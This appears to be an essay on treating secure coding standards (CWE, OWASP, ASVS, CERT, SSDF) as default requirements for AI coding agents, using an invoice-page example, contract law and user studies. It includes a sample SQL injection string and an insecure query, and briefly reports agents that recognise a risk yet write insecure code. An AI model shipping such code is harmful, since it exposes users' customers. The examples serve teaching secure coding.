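# Secure coding standards as default requirements for AI coding agents

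## Coding agents, software weaknesses and the written security standards

A coding agent is a language model that plans, edits files, runs commands and tests its work until it has finished a software task. People give it requests in ordinary language, and most of those requests describe what the software should do without mentioning security. Security organisations have spent more than twenty years publishing guidance on the mistakes that let attackers into software and the properties that keep them out. Treating secure coding standards as default requirements means assuming that some of this guidance applies to every request unless the user waives it. Whether that makes sense depends partly on what agents do when a request doesn't mention security, and partly on what the published documents contain, because they differ considerably in kind.

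### One request, two unsafe pages

Take a small shop that bills its customers through a website. The owner asks an agent for "a page that shows an invoice by its number". The agent might write this, in the programming language Python:

```python
@app.get("/invoice")
def show_invoice():
    number = request.args["number"]
    row = db.execute(
        "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = '" + number + "'"
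    ).fetchone()
    return render_template("invoice.html", invoice=row)
```

The function takes the number from the web address, joins it into a command in SQL (the language in which programs query databases) and displays the row that comes back. A customer who asks for invoice 1042 gets invoice 1042, so the page does what the owner wanted. But the single quotes around the number are all that separates data from command, and a visitor can type a single quote too. Someone who enters `' OR 'a'='a` instead of a number turns the command into this:

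```sql
SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = '' OR 'a'='a'
```

Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition is true for every invoice in the table, and the page displays whichever comes first. This attack is called SQL injection. MITRE's *CWE-89*, the entry for it in a public catalogue of software mistakes, uses nearly the same attack string and then describes worse attacks. For instance, on database servers that accept several statements in one call, an attacker can append a command that deletes the table's contents.

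The standard cure is a parameterized query. The program sends the command and the number separately, and the database never reads the number as part of the command:

```python
row = db.execute(
    "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = ?", (number,)
).fetchone()
```

The trick with the quotes now fails. Yet a customer who has received invoice 1042 can change the address to 1043 and read a stranger's bill, because no line of the program asks whose invoice it is. MITRE's *CWE-639* covers this mistake, and its sample code happens to be an invoice lookup as well. The query there is properly parameterized, and the interface offers each user only a list of that user's own invoices. An attacker ignores the list and requests any number directly. For the shop, the repair is one more condition:

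```python
row = db.execute(
    "SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE number = ? AND customer_id = ?",
    (number, current_user.id)
).fetchone()
```

The change is short, but it depends on facts that were not in the request: customers log in, each invoice belongs to one of them, and nobody else, such as a bookkeeper, needs to open it through this page.

Fixing one of these mistakes does not fix the other. The vulnerable example in MITRE's SQL injection entry includes an ownership condition, but the injected text defeats it. SQL evaluates AND before OR, so the injected always-true clause applies regardless of owner and the query returns everybody's items. Conversely, a correctly parameterized query with no ownership condition still lets a visitor read other people's records by trying different ID numbers.

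### What an agent settles without saying so

Given the owner's request, an agent typically searches the project for the files that define the database and the existing pages. It drafts a plan, writes the function and the page template, starts the application or runs its tests, reads the error messages, corrects the code and repeats the process until the page works. The feedback is mostly about whether the code functions, so a page that fails to load produces an error message, but one that loads and shows a user someone else's invoice does not.

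The agent also has to make decisions that the owner never raised. It must decide whether visitors need to log in and, if so, whether any login is enough or only that of the customer who owes the money. It must decide what the page displays when a query fails. MITRE's SQL injection entry warns that an error message revealing the query's structure helps an attacker tailor the next attempt. The agent must also choose which database account the application uses. The same entry advises giving that account only the privileges the task needs, so that a successful attack reaches less. An owner who looks up one invoice on the finished page does not see any of these choices.

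MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines authentication as verifying who somebody is, and authorization as determining whether that person may have access to a given resource. An agent that adds a login form to the invoice page has supplied authentication but not authorization, so customer 17 can log in correctly and still read customer 18's bill.

MITRE also defines a product's security policy as the set of behaviours, properties and resources that are valid in its operation, and adds that the policy is generally implicit, either in the code or in the programmer's assumptions. This was already awkward when the programmer was an employee who knew the business. When an agent writes the code, the assumptions come from a model that may have only the business's files to go on, and the owner may never learn what those assumptions were.

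### Weakness, vulnerability, exploit

A weakness is a type of mistake in code or design that can make software open to attack, and the same weakness can occur in many products. A vulnerability is an instance of a weakness in a specific product that an attacker can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of something. This distinction follows MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. An exploit is the input, program or series of steps an attacker uses to take advantage of a vulnerability.

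In the shop, the weakness is building a query by joining strings, the vulnerability is the live invoice page that does so, and the exploit is `' OR 'a'='a`. For the missing ownership check, the exploit is the number 1043. It looks like ordinary input, and another customer legitimately enters the same number every month.

MITRE defines a weakness as something that could contribute to a vulnerability "under certain circumstances", so not every weakness is a vulnerability. For example, if only the owner runs the joined query, in a script on a laptop with numbers from their own files, outsiders have no way to exploit it. A count of the weaknesses in code can therefore overstate the number of ways to attack it.

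### CWE and its Top 25

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalogue that includes both invoice mistakes. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains it with sponsorship from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security. MITRE released the current edition, CWE 5.0, on 28 October 2026. It has 1,477 entries, of which 956 are weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Most of the rest are groupings and views that sort the weaknesses for different readers.

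Each weakness has a number, a description, typical consequences, possible remedies and often a sample of bad code. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) lists four levels of abstraction for the entries, from most abstract to most specific: pillar, class, base and variant. For example, the missing ownership check is CWE-639, "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key", a base weakness. It falls under the class Incorrect Authorization and the pillar Improper Access Control, and it has a variant for cases where the key is the primary key of an SQL table. MITRE recommends labelling real vulnerabilities at the base and variant levels, since a programmer learns little about what to change from a label such as "improper access control".

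A catalogue of 956 mistakes does not say which ones matter most. For that MITRE publishes a yearly ranking, the CWE Top 25. CISA's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) announced the latest edition on 11 December 2025, and MITRE's news page had no successor by the end of October 2026. The ranking comes out of a calculation, which MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) sets out. The raw material is 39,080 records of vulnerabilities from CVE, the public list of known vulnerabilities in specific products, all from the year to 1 June 2025. Most carry a label that names the underlying CWE weakness. For each weakness MITRE computes:

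```text
frequency = (count - lowest count) / (highest count - lowest count)
severity  = (average CVSS - lowest CVSS) / (highest CVSS - lowest CVSS)
score     = frequency × severity × 100
```

CVSS is a standard severity score that runs up to 10. In an invented example, the most common weakness has 8,001 records, the rarest has 1, and severity scores run from 2 to 10. A weakness with 2,001 records and an average severity of 8 gets 0.25 × 0.75 × 100, or 18.75. A weakness with 201 records and the maximum severity of 10 gets only 2.5. Because the formula multiplies frequency by severity, a rare mistake stays low on the list however much damage it does. MITRE intends this, because it believes the list should not highlight mistakes that developers are not making.

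MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks SQL injection second, behind cross-site scripting (a flaw that lets an attacker plant code in a page that other people view). Missing Authorization is fourth, up from ninth the year before, and CWE-639 is 24th, up from 30th.

These positions depend on how the records are labelled. MITRE picked out 9,468 records whose labels looked too abstract or possibly wrong, and the organisations that had published them corrected or confirmed 2,459. For 2025, MITRE also counted the labels as they stood instead of mapping them to a simplified set of 130 weaknesses, so part of the movement since 2024 comes from the change in method. CVE records describe vulnerabilities that somebody found and published, mostly in products with many users. A page that an agent wrote for one shop will probably never have a record, even if it is vulnerable.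 The Top 25 is therefore decent evidence of which mistakes recur in published software, but only indirect evidence of which mistakes agents make.

### OWASP: a list of risks and a list of requirements

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes two documents that people easily confuse. The better known is the OWASP Top 10, a list of broad categories of risk to web applications. According to *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), a review for penetration testers by the security firm NVISO, the list dates from 2003 and the 2025 edition is the eighth. OWASP (2025) lists the categories in this order: Broken Access Control, Security Misconfiguration, Software Supply Chain Failures, Cryptographic Failures, Injection, Insecure Design, Authentication Failures, Software or Data Integrity Failures, Security Logging and Alerting Failures, and Mishandling of Exceptional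 Conditions.

OWASP ranks access control first and injection fifth, while the CWE Top 25 ranks SQL injection far above CWE-639. The rankings differ partly because MITRE splits access control failures across several entries (Missing Authorization in 4th place, Incorrect Authorization in 17th, Improper Access Control in 19th, CWE-639 in 24th), while OWASP groups them under one heading. CWE-639's 24th place therefore doesn't mean that letting users see strangers' invoices is a minor problem.

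OWASP calls the Top 10 an awareness document for developers, but many organisations use it as a standard. In its advice to them, written for the 2021 edition, OWASP describes the list as "the bare minimum and just a starting point" for coding or testing. MITRE's catalogue of weaknesses has a grouping for each OWASP category. On its page for injection, *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A05:2025*, MITRE prohibits using that grouping to label a real vulnerability. A more specific entry, such as CWE-89, describes the mistake that has to be fixed.

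OWASP's other document, the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), reads more like a specification. OWASP describes it as a basis for testing the technical security controls of web applications and as a list of requirements for developers. arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*, an entry in a software quality reference, adds that teams can use it directly in code reviews, testing and procurement. The current release is version 5.0.0, from May 2025. Each requirement begins with "Verify" and belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is the smallest set, and each higher level adds requirements for applications where more is at stake. For the invoice page, a reviewer using ASVS would verify that database queries are parameterized or otherwise safe from injection, and that people can reach only the data they have explicit permission to access. The reviewer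 can answer yes or no to each of these requirements, which is hard to do with a category like "Broken Access Control".

### CERT rules and the NIST framework

The CERT coding standards deal much more directly with code. The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, publishes a separate standard for each language it covers, including C, C++ and Java. Each standard separates rules from recommendations. Code that breaks a rule probably contains a defect that affects security or reliability, and a reviewer can confirm the violation by examining the code. A recommendation is advice on good practice, and code that departs from it is not necessarily defective. A rule normally comes with a noncompliant example and a compliant one. The institute updates the standards online, and the C standard also has a fixed 2016 edition.

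The CERT standards are organised by language, which makes them precise but leaves some languages uncovered. The shop's page is written in Python, which has no CERT standard. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a secure coding guide for Python, and CWE 5.0 added a view of the weaknesses that this guide addresses.

The Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) covers the organisation that makes the software and hardly deals with code. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.1 in February 2022 and a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025. The framework's practices fall into four groups: preparing the organisation, protecting the software from tampering, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities after release. A company could follow the framework conscientiously and still ship the faulty invoice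 page, although its reviews should make that less likely.

Single entries show the differences of form better than any description:

| Document | What one entry is | An entry that bears on the invoice page |
|---|---|---|
| CWE | A type of mistake | CWE-639: the software "does not prevent one user from gaining access to another user's data or record" |
| CWE Top 25 (2025) | A mistake with a rank | 24th: "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key" |
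| OWASP Top 10 (2025) | A category of risk | A01:2025: "Broken Access Control" |
| ASVS 5.0 | A requirement to verify | In paraphrase: verify that people can reach only the data items they have explicit permission for |
| CERT (Java) | A rule for one language | IDS00-J: "Prevent SQL injection" |
| SSDF 1.1 | A practice for an organisation | PW.5: "Create Source Code by Adhering to Secure Coding Practices" |

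An owner who told an agent to "follow secure coding standards" would be asking for quite different things depending on the document. The SSDF entry leaves the reader to find another standard. The CERT rule covers the query but not who may see the result. The CWE entry describes the fault exactly but, as a catalogue entry, doesn't require anyone to avoid it. CWE numbers do at least help readers move between documents. OWASP maps its Top 10 categories to specific CWE entries, and MITRE lists CWE-639 under Broken Access Control, so a reviewer who finds the missing ownership check can give it a name that users of either list will recognise.

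## When a security standard applies without being asked for

The shop's invoice page doesn't check whether an invoice belongs to the person viewing it. This weakness is catalogued as CWE-639, but that doesn't establish whether the agent did its job badly. The agent built what the owner asked for, a page that shows an invoice by its number. Anyone who calls the page defective has to claim that the request included requirements the owner didn't state.

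### What makes a requirement a default

A default requirement is one that a request doesn't mention but that software must still meet to fulfill the request. It applies unless the user decides to waive it.

Silence needs a test, and Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsaid, Unsafe?*, offer a usable one. They study language models that write chip designs from specifications which describe what a circuit should do and leave out how to protect it. For a specification s and a weakness w, they write content(s) for the constraints that s states. O(w) is the set of obligations that any design free of w must meet. The specification is incomplete when it fails to entail at least one of them:

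```text
Incomplete(s, w)  ⇔  there is an o in O(w) such that content(s) does not entail o
```

The test is whether a specification entails a security requirement, whatever words it uses. If a specification requires a buffer to read as zero after use, it already requires erasing any secrets in that buffer, even if the word "security" never appears. Similarly, "customers can open their own invoices and nobody else's" would have made the ownership check explicit. The owner's actual sentence entails neither that check nor protection against SQL injection.

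The formula finds what is missing relative to a given weakness. It leaves open whether the owner wanted software free of that weakness, and anyone who calls the requirement a default is assuming that the answer is yes. Default requirements also have some close neighbours:

| Kind | Applies if nobody mentions it? | Can the user remove it? | Example for the invoice page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit requirement | No | Yes, by changing the request | Look the invoice up by its number |
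| Default requirement | Yes | Yes, by waiving it | Keep details of the query out of error messages |
| Rule the user cannot waive | Yes | No | Keep customers' bills away from strangers |
| Recommendation | Only as advice | There is nothing to remove | Keep functions short |

If a security standard applies only when requested, the owner must know enough to ask for it. If it is a recommendation, the agent may ignore it without telling the user. If it is a default, anyone who wants less security has to say so, and the agent has to tell the user about anything it leaves out.

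### Four premises and their weak points

The case for treating security standards this way runs as follows:

1. Whoever asks for working software wants it to be safe for its evident use.
2. Most users cannot list the weaknesses that the software would have to avoid.
3. Published standards record what competent developers already do.
4. Meeting those standards usually costs little.

Therefore conformity with the standards is part of the request unless the user waives it.

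Experienced buyers of software would dispute the first premise. In contracting, "if you don't specifically ask for it, you don't get it", according to *OWASP Legal Project* (2005), a post on the security specialist David Wheeler's weblog. Careful buyers do ask, and a law firm's guide, Foley's *Integrating Information Security Into the Technology Development Process*, includes a sample warranty in which the vendor promises to use best practices for secure coding, such as the CERT standards. If people who want security put it in the contract, an owner's silence can look like evidence that they didn't want it, or didn't want it at the price.

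That inference works only for people who knew they had a choice. A bank's purchasing department that leaves security out probably did so deliberately, while a shop owner typing one sentence probably didn't. Wheeler was also describing what buyers received, and he thought it was a problem that needed fixing. A better test of what the owner wants is whether they would, if asked, let any customer read any other customer's bill. The owner would almost certainly say no, and surveys can check whether users in general would agree.

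Even a two-word instruction like "Follow OWASP", which spares the owner from listing weaknesses, requires the owner to know that it is needed, so its brevity is a weak objection to the second premise. Jeff Williams observes in *Let's Sue The Idiots*, an OWASP wiki article on what happens when an outsourced website turns out to be insecure, that a buyer is badly placed to know which vulnerabilities might occur. Professionals leave security out of functional descriptions too. Yang and colleagues examined OpenTitan, an open-source chip project whose rules require engineers to record security countermeasures in a separate configuration file. They counted 283 countermeasures across 28 components, all of them in the configuration files. This is only one project, which they picked as the strongest case among their sources, but it shows that people who have thought carefully about security can still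 write a purely functional description. Unlike OpenTitan's engineers, the shop owner has no separate file that covers security.

The third premise is the weakest. Williams concedes that the vast majority of developers lack a strong understanding of security, and the CWE Top 25 lists mistakes that developers keep making. Restricting the premise to "competent" developers makes it circular if competence means following the standard. A less circular defence starts from the measures themselves. Williams notes that developers have understood most of these vulnerabilities for many years and can avoid them without difficulty. Different bodies have also converged on some of the same measures, such as protection against SQL injection, which appears in CWE, ASVS and the CERT rules for Java. The premise is credible where the documents agree like this, but much less so for the more demanding levels of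 ASVS.

Williams argues both sides on cost. He tells customers that a secure application takes more effort and would almost certainly have had a higher price, but he tells developers that security wouldn't have added much to their bid if the customer had raised it. Both can be true because some security measures take far more work than others. A parameterized query is no longer than a joined string, whereas the design-level problems in Williams's example would have taken many months to repair. Instructions about security may also lead an agent to build more than the user wanted, and they can make the result less likely to work. When Yang and colleagues put the relevant CWE entry into the prompt, the average functional pass rates of their five models fell from 73–79% to 56–64%, while the share of designs that passed both the functional and the security tests rose from 8–32% to 47–54%. This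 is a large gain for users who need both, but a loss for users who need only the function. These figures favour a requirement that users can waive over one that binds everybody.

The argument thus supports a limited default, made up of measures that take little effort and that several standards share. Williams takes a similar middle position on contracts, because a default of zero security would put the whole burden on the buyer and a default of perfect security would expose developers to unlimited liability. He would have courts read into contracts the basic requirements that both sides would have accepted had they discussed them, with the OWASP Top Ten as a starting point.

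Legal theorists distinguish two kinds of default rule. Some copy what most parties would choose, while others set terms that few would choose, to make people negotiate. A security default is mainly the first kind, but it also prompts some negotiation. An agent must raise a security measure with the user before skipping it, and the user may never have heard of it.

### How contract law fills a silence

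In Williams's example, National Widgets hires Front End Associates to build a website under a contract that lists many functions but no security requirements. The site runs for about 18 months without incident before reviewers find serious problems in six of the Top Ten categories. Front End answers that it cannot be liable for requirements that did not exist when the parties signed. Williams's best guess is that a court would split the difference. However, courts have established ways to supply terms that a contract leaves out.

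Merchantable quality is one such standard. The Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) is a model law that US states adopt with variations. Under New York's version, which the New York State Senate publishes as *Implied Warranty* (2014), goods from a merchant must at least pass without objection in the trade and be fit for their ordinary purposes. According to the official comment, which the D.C. Council (1963) reproduces, buyers take this so much for granted that excluding it risks surprising them and calls for special precaution. The price, according to the comment, is also an excellent index of what the seller owes. The invoice page fails the first test, because few web developers would accept without objection a page that shows customers each other's bills.

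A seller may also owe fitness for a particular purpose if the seller has reason to know what the buyer needs the goods for and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill. The official comment (D.C. Council, 1963) gives the example of shoes, which people generally buy to walk on ordinary ground, though a seller may know that a customer picked a certain pair for climbing mountains. An agent that has read the shop's project files has similar reason to expect that the public will use the page and that the database holds many people's bills. But buyers who supply the technical specifications themselves take on responsibility for those specifications.

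For services, the UK's *Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982* requires a business to work with reasonable care and skill. In *Spring inspection* (2026), HCR Law reminds commercial clients that this term applies automatically unless the contract expressly excludes it. The test concerns how the work is done more than the result. A careful developer may meet it and still deliver an obscure flaw, but would find it harder to meet after failing to consider whether a page could show one customer's invoice to another.

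Of these routes, usage of trade sounds most like a published standard, but it is probably the weakest. The New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014) defines it as a practice that people in a trade observe so regularly that others may justifiably expect it. A trade code can embody such a usage, but someone must prove as a fact that the usage exists, and the express terms of a contract override it. This raises the same problem as the third premise, since OWASP can publish ASVS without any developer following it. A claim about care and skill doesn't require proof that most developers follow good practice.

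International sales law, under the UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG), addresses standards that the parties never mentioned. *Standards and Conformity of the Goods under Article 35 CISG* (2018) lists 14 factors for deciding whether such a standard applies, including the parties' expertise, the price, the standard's prominence and the existence of competing standards. The CISG Advisory Council, the group of contract scholars that issued this guidance, also warns against inferring an unspoken agreement lightly. A powerful and sophisticated buyer who could have written the standard into the contract, but didn't, probably did not mean to require it.

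Two food cases show when a seller may or may not be bound by a standard the contract does not name. A Dutch company added potassium bromate, which can cause cancer, to flour it sold to a Belgian buyer for resale in Mozambique. The contract named no standard for additives, and Mozambique in practice let such flour in. The court still held the company liable because the company had declared the flour to be of very high quality, knew that the Netherlands and the EU had banned the substance, and had ignored an international food code that both countries had agreed to use. In the other case, summarised in the United Nations digest of decisions on the convention, a seller delivered shellfish with high levels of cadmium. The buyer's country recommended cadmium limits but did not legally require them, and the court found that delivery to a storage facility there did not amount to an agreement to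 meet them.

Like the cadmium limits, OWASP's documents are recommendations without legal force of their own. But a developer who knows that joined queries are dangerous and advertises high-quality work is closer to the flour seller. In the council's view, the standard that counts is the one in force when the parties make the contract, so that the seller's obligations don't change afterwards. For an agent, this would be the edition current at the time of the request, and a later request to rework the page would bring in the edition current then.

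The comparison with agents holds on the central point, because one side knows far more, the other relies on it, and the request leaves out most of the important matters. It fails on legal obligations, because an agent is not a party to a contract and cannot pay damages. Any rights the owner has are against a company, under that company's terms. Lawyers also dispute whether software counts as goods. The UCC's warranty of merchantability covers only goods that a merchant sells, and a page that an agent writes to order looks more like a service. Courts usually apply implied terms after something has gone wrong, to decide who bears the loss, whereas an agent needs the requirement before it writes the first line. Contract law therefore supports the reasoning behind default requirements but doesn't make them enforceable against an agent.

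### The OWASP contract annex

OWASP wrote a document that clients and developers could attach to a software contract to make its security terms explicit. In February 2005, when the document was new, Williams asked the members of a secure coding mailing list for comments on it in *Secure software development contract annex*. OWASP explains in the introduction that most contracts do not address security and that the parties often have dramatically different views of what they agreed. The terms are negotiable, and OWASP urges readers to consult a lawyer.

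Some of the clauses are quite demanding. In one OWASP example, the developer agrees to provide and follow secure coding guidelines, and at least one other developer must review all code against them before unit testing. OWASP's *How to specify verification requirements in contracts* gives a version of clause 9(e) that requires the developer to test the application against an agreed standard such as ASVS and give the client the findings. Wheeler welcomed the annex as a first draft but wanted additions such as automated examination of code. He also pointed out that there are many more common vulnerabilities than the ten on OWASP's list.

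OWASP's complaint was that the parties disagreed about what silence meant, not that they agreed it meant nothing. That is a reply to a sceptic who cites the annex against default requirements because nobody would need to write these terms down if they already applied. The annex is also meant for two parties who negotiate. OWASP's handout *Contract Annex* describes it as a framework for discussion that the parties should tailor once they agree. The shop's owner will not negotiate a dozen clauses with a coding agent over one page. A default requirement would apply some of the same content without negotiation and leave only the exceptions to discuss.

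Somebody still has to give the agent that content. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) hypothesises that agents may not reliably decide on their own which security properties a task calls for, and that supplying the applicable requirements as the agent starts work will make its code more secure. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026), a study of applications that people built by instructing agents in plain language, recommends a stricter approach, in which developers of agents turn recurring unstated requirements, such as access checks on the server, into rules that software can check at every stage. The researchers had seen agents explicitly recognise a risk and still write the insecure code, so they want an unresolved risk to stop the work rather than end up as a comment in the code, as it may today.

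### Waivers and hard cases

A default that users can waive needs a rule about what counts as waiving it. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-316* sets out the UCC's rules for implied warranties. A seller who wants to exclude the warranty of merchantability must mention merchantability by name and, in a written contract, make the exclusion conspicuous. Plain expressions such as "as is" also work, because buyers commonly understand them. Buyers who have examined the goods lose protection against defects that the examination ought to have revealed. This last rule would do little to excuse an agent, because a user who tests its code by looking up one invoice doesn't learn who else can open it.

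A user's waiver of a security standard should show that they know roughly what they are giving up. "Keep it simple" doesn't show this, but "This is only for me, don't bother with security" does, and it waives protection against risks that fall on the user. An agent given that waiver can comply without discussion, ask before it builds, or build and disclose what it left out.

Suppose the owner wants a throwaway script that adds up last month's invoices on a laptop. The agent should write it. The default covers what is safe for the evident use, and here only the owner supplies input. Under the UCC comment, a seller of second-hand goods similarly owes only the quality appropriate to goods of that description. The agent may as well parameterize the query, since that takes no extra effort, but asking about access rights would waste the owner's time. If the script contains the database password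 in readable form, the agent should disclose that, because people do pass scripts on, but one sentence is enough.

A prototype is harder because its use changes. The owner asks for a quick demonstration of the invoice page, with invented customers, to show a business partner. The agent can leave out the login if it discloses the omission in its reply and in a project file, since the chat may be gone by the time the omission matters. Three months later the owner writes "put it online with the real data". The earlier waiver doesn't cover this new request because the evident use is different. The agent should build the missing login and ownership check before it publishes anything, and ask about whatever it cannot infer, such as whether the bookkeeper needs access. If the owner copies the files to a server without any agent, the only protection left is a weak one, the note in the project.

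A teacher might ask for an invoice page with an SQL injection hole so that students can practise the attack. The agent should include the hole, because explicit requirements override defaults and a parameterized query would ruin the exercise. The other security defaults still apply unless the lesson requires otherwise. The teacher hasn't agreed to let strangers attack the students' laptops, so the program should accept connections only from the machine it runs on and contain invented data. The agent should tell the teacher about these choices. It needs to ask only if something doesn't fit, for example if the project's settings point to a live shop.

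"Skip the login" is the instruction most likely to mislead. It could mean that the owner will add a login later, that the company network already keeps outsiders away, or that customers find passwords annoying. For a page of opening hours, the agent should simply comply. For the invoice page, it should ask who is supposed to be able to open an invoice, because without a login the program has no current customer to compare with the invoice's owner and so can't check ownership either. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* warns that agents sometimes follow insecure specifications too literally, as an agent would here if it removed the login without asking. Asking may also lead to a better design, such as putting a long random code in each invoice's address and sending that address only to the customer concerned. Customers then wouldn't need a password, and nobody could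 open other invoices by guessing the next number.

Finally, the owner may fully understand the risk and not care: "I know customers could read each other's bills. Publish it." This waiver is clear, but the protection belongs to the customers, who have not agreed to give it up and will probably never hear of the decision. The owner therefore cannot waive the ownership check here, and the agent should decline to publish the page with real data, say why, and offer to add the check.

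Almost every website affects third parties, so this exception could eliminate the freedom to waive a standard. It must be limited to serious and foreseeable harm to people outside the conversation. For smaller risks, such as an error message that reveals a little too much about the database, disclosing the risk should be enough. The agent may also be wrong about the facts. Some organisations publish their bills deliberately, and if the project gives any sign of that, the agent should ask before it refuses.

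## What users expect and what vendors and product law promise

Suppose the shop's owner finds out that customers can open each other's bills, and protests that they expected the bills to stay private. The owner may mean that they predicted privacy because they assumed the agent had dealt with it, that they would have asked for it if they had thought of it, or that they were entitled to it. One of these can be true without the others. An owner who reads the news may predict that the page will leak, but still want it not to and be entitled to a page that doesn't.

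The argument for default requirements depends mainly on what users would want. Their predictions about the agent also matter in practice, because an owner who believes it has handled security has little reason to check the code or bring up the subject. Users' entitlements determine who is responsible for any resulting damage.

### Misplaced confidence

The best-known evidence on predictions is old by the standards of the field. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) analysed how 47 people, most of them students, did on five programming tasks with security pitfalls. They randomly assigned 33 people to have access to an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex, an early model that wrote code on request but did not plan or test anything, and 14 to work without it. The people with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks.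 When adding a name and an age to an SQL table, 36% of them left the query open to injection, compared with 7% of the others.

Yet on every task the assisted group rated its own answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs. On a task about keeping a program inside one folder, people with insecure answers also trusted the assistant more, rating their trust at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for people with secure answers.

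The well-known difference in security fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056) when Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and controlled for training and experience. In a later study of a newer tool, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) recruited 159 developers through the freelance marketplace Upwork to build a small website with user accounts. A third worked without AI, a third with the free version of Google's Gemini and a third with the paid version. Among those whose code worked, security scores averaged 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, though the differences were not significant. About 10% of the Gemini users left an SQL injection hole, against 21% of the group without AI. But in every group more than nine in ten left out protection against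 forged requests, in which another website makes a logged-in visitor's browser do something the visitor did not intend.

Those scores are low for people who were told to pay attention to security. Perry and colleagues also told participants that the problems were "security-related". So neither experiment provides much evidence about users who haven't thought about security.

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) come closer to that situation in *From Preventive to Reactive*. They interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security, then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, a coding agent, on tasks that didn't mention it. None of the 14 raised security in their first prompt, although they had just been discussing it (the number is 12 in one passage of the paper). Only two caught a flaw that the task hadn't pointed out. One noticed that the agent's code for editing a profile took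 the user's identity from the request, so anybody could edit anybody's profile, which is much the same mistake as the one on the invoice page. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained.

The research setting may exaggerate the carelessness, since one engineer was satisfied with his result but said he wouldn't have been in his actual job. The sample is also tiny. Still, the participants were professionals who could name the relevant vulnerabilities when an interviewer asked.

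Users who can't program have fewer chances to correct a wrong prediction. Jha et al. (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, use the term "vibe coding" for building software mainly by describing it to an AI, and note that people with limited programming knowledge may struggle to spot vulnerabilities in what they create. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 informally published sources with first-hand accounts, documents users who trusted the AI uncritically, skipped tests or left the checking to the AI. People who publish accounts of their projects aren't a random sample, so the review is better evidence that these habits exist than of how common they are.

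Developers interviewed for *The Vibe Shift in Software Engineering* (2026) sound more careful. They said they only partly trusted AI output and checked its logic and security by hand. Given what Bappy and colleagues observed, these accounts are probably a better guide to what developers think they should do than to what they do.

### What users would want if asked

Few researchers have asked users directly what they expect. The survey in *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) comes fairly close. All 162 participants, who build software by prompting, answered an open question about what would make AI-generated code easier and safer to use or trust. Reliability and correctness came up most often, while safety, privacy and risk control was the least common theme. Answers were broadly similar across levels of programming experience.

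Users may care about security more than this result suggests. People tend to answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, and those who have just spent an evening on a page that wouldn't load will think of reliability. Some may also have counted security as part of correctness. Respondents did not have to choose between an invoice page that works and one that also keeps bills private.

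The evidence about what users want is thus mostly indirect, and it supports some defaults better than others. We can assume without a survey that a shop owner doesn't want strangers reading the shop's invoices. But there isn't enough survey evidence to tell whether the same owner would want customers to enter a second code at every login, because that adds a step for the customers.

### What hired programmers do unasked

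An owner might reasonably expect an agent to do what a hired programmer would do. Researchers have tested what hired programmers do when asked to store passwords, a task on which security specialists agree.

A website should never keep its users' passwords in readable form. The usual method is to put each password through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to perform but impractical to reverse, and store only the result. The website also includes a random value, called a salt, in each calculation so that two people with the same password get different results. A thief who copies the database then has to guess the passwords one by one.

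In *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) posed as a start-up that had lost its developer and hired 43 freelancers to finish the registration code for a photo-sharing website. About half the job descriptions asked for secure password storage, and the rest didn't mention it. If a freelancer delivered code that stored passwords in readable form, the researchers pointed this out and asked whether they could store the password securely.

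Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, gave a similar task to 80 freelancers between February and June 2024, when ChatGPT and its competitors were widely available. These freelancers knew they were in a study. The researchers told half of them to use an AI tool and let the other half choose whether to use one. They also asked half of each group to store the passwords securely. The table counts the freelancers whose first submission hashed the passwords, even with an outdated function such as MD5. It leaves out one freelancer from 2019 who suspected the task was part of a study.

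| Freelancers | Security not mentioned | Security requested |
|---|---|---|
| Naiakshina and colleagues | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Yardim and colleagues, free choice of tools | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Yardim and colleagues, instructed to use AI | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Many of the freelancers in the earlier study thought it was the client's job to specify security. One asked where the requirements mentioned password encryption and wanted an extra €20 to add it. Of the 30 who said they store passwords securely even without instructions, 14 had sent an insecure first version. Higher pay made no significant difference, though the groups were too small to rule out an effect.

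AI tools did little to change this attitude. In a smaller laboratory study that Yardim and colleagues ran with 21 students, ChatGPT recommended a good hash function to one student while advising on how to make the code work. The student adopted everything except the hash function. The tools did help people who gave them a security requirement. Of the 20 freelancers given both a security requirement and an instruction to use AI, all 13 who used it hashed the passwords at the first attempt, compared with only one of the seven who didn't.

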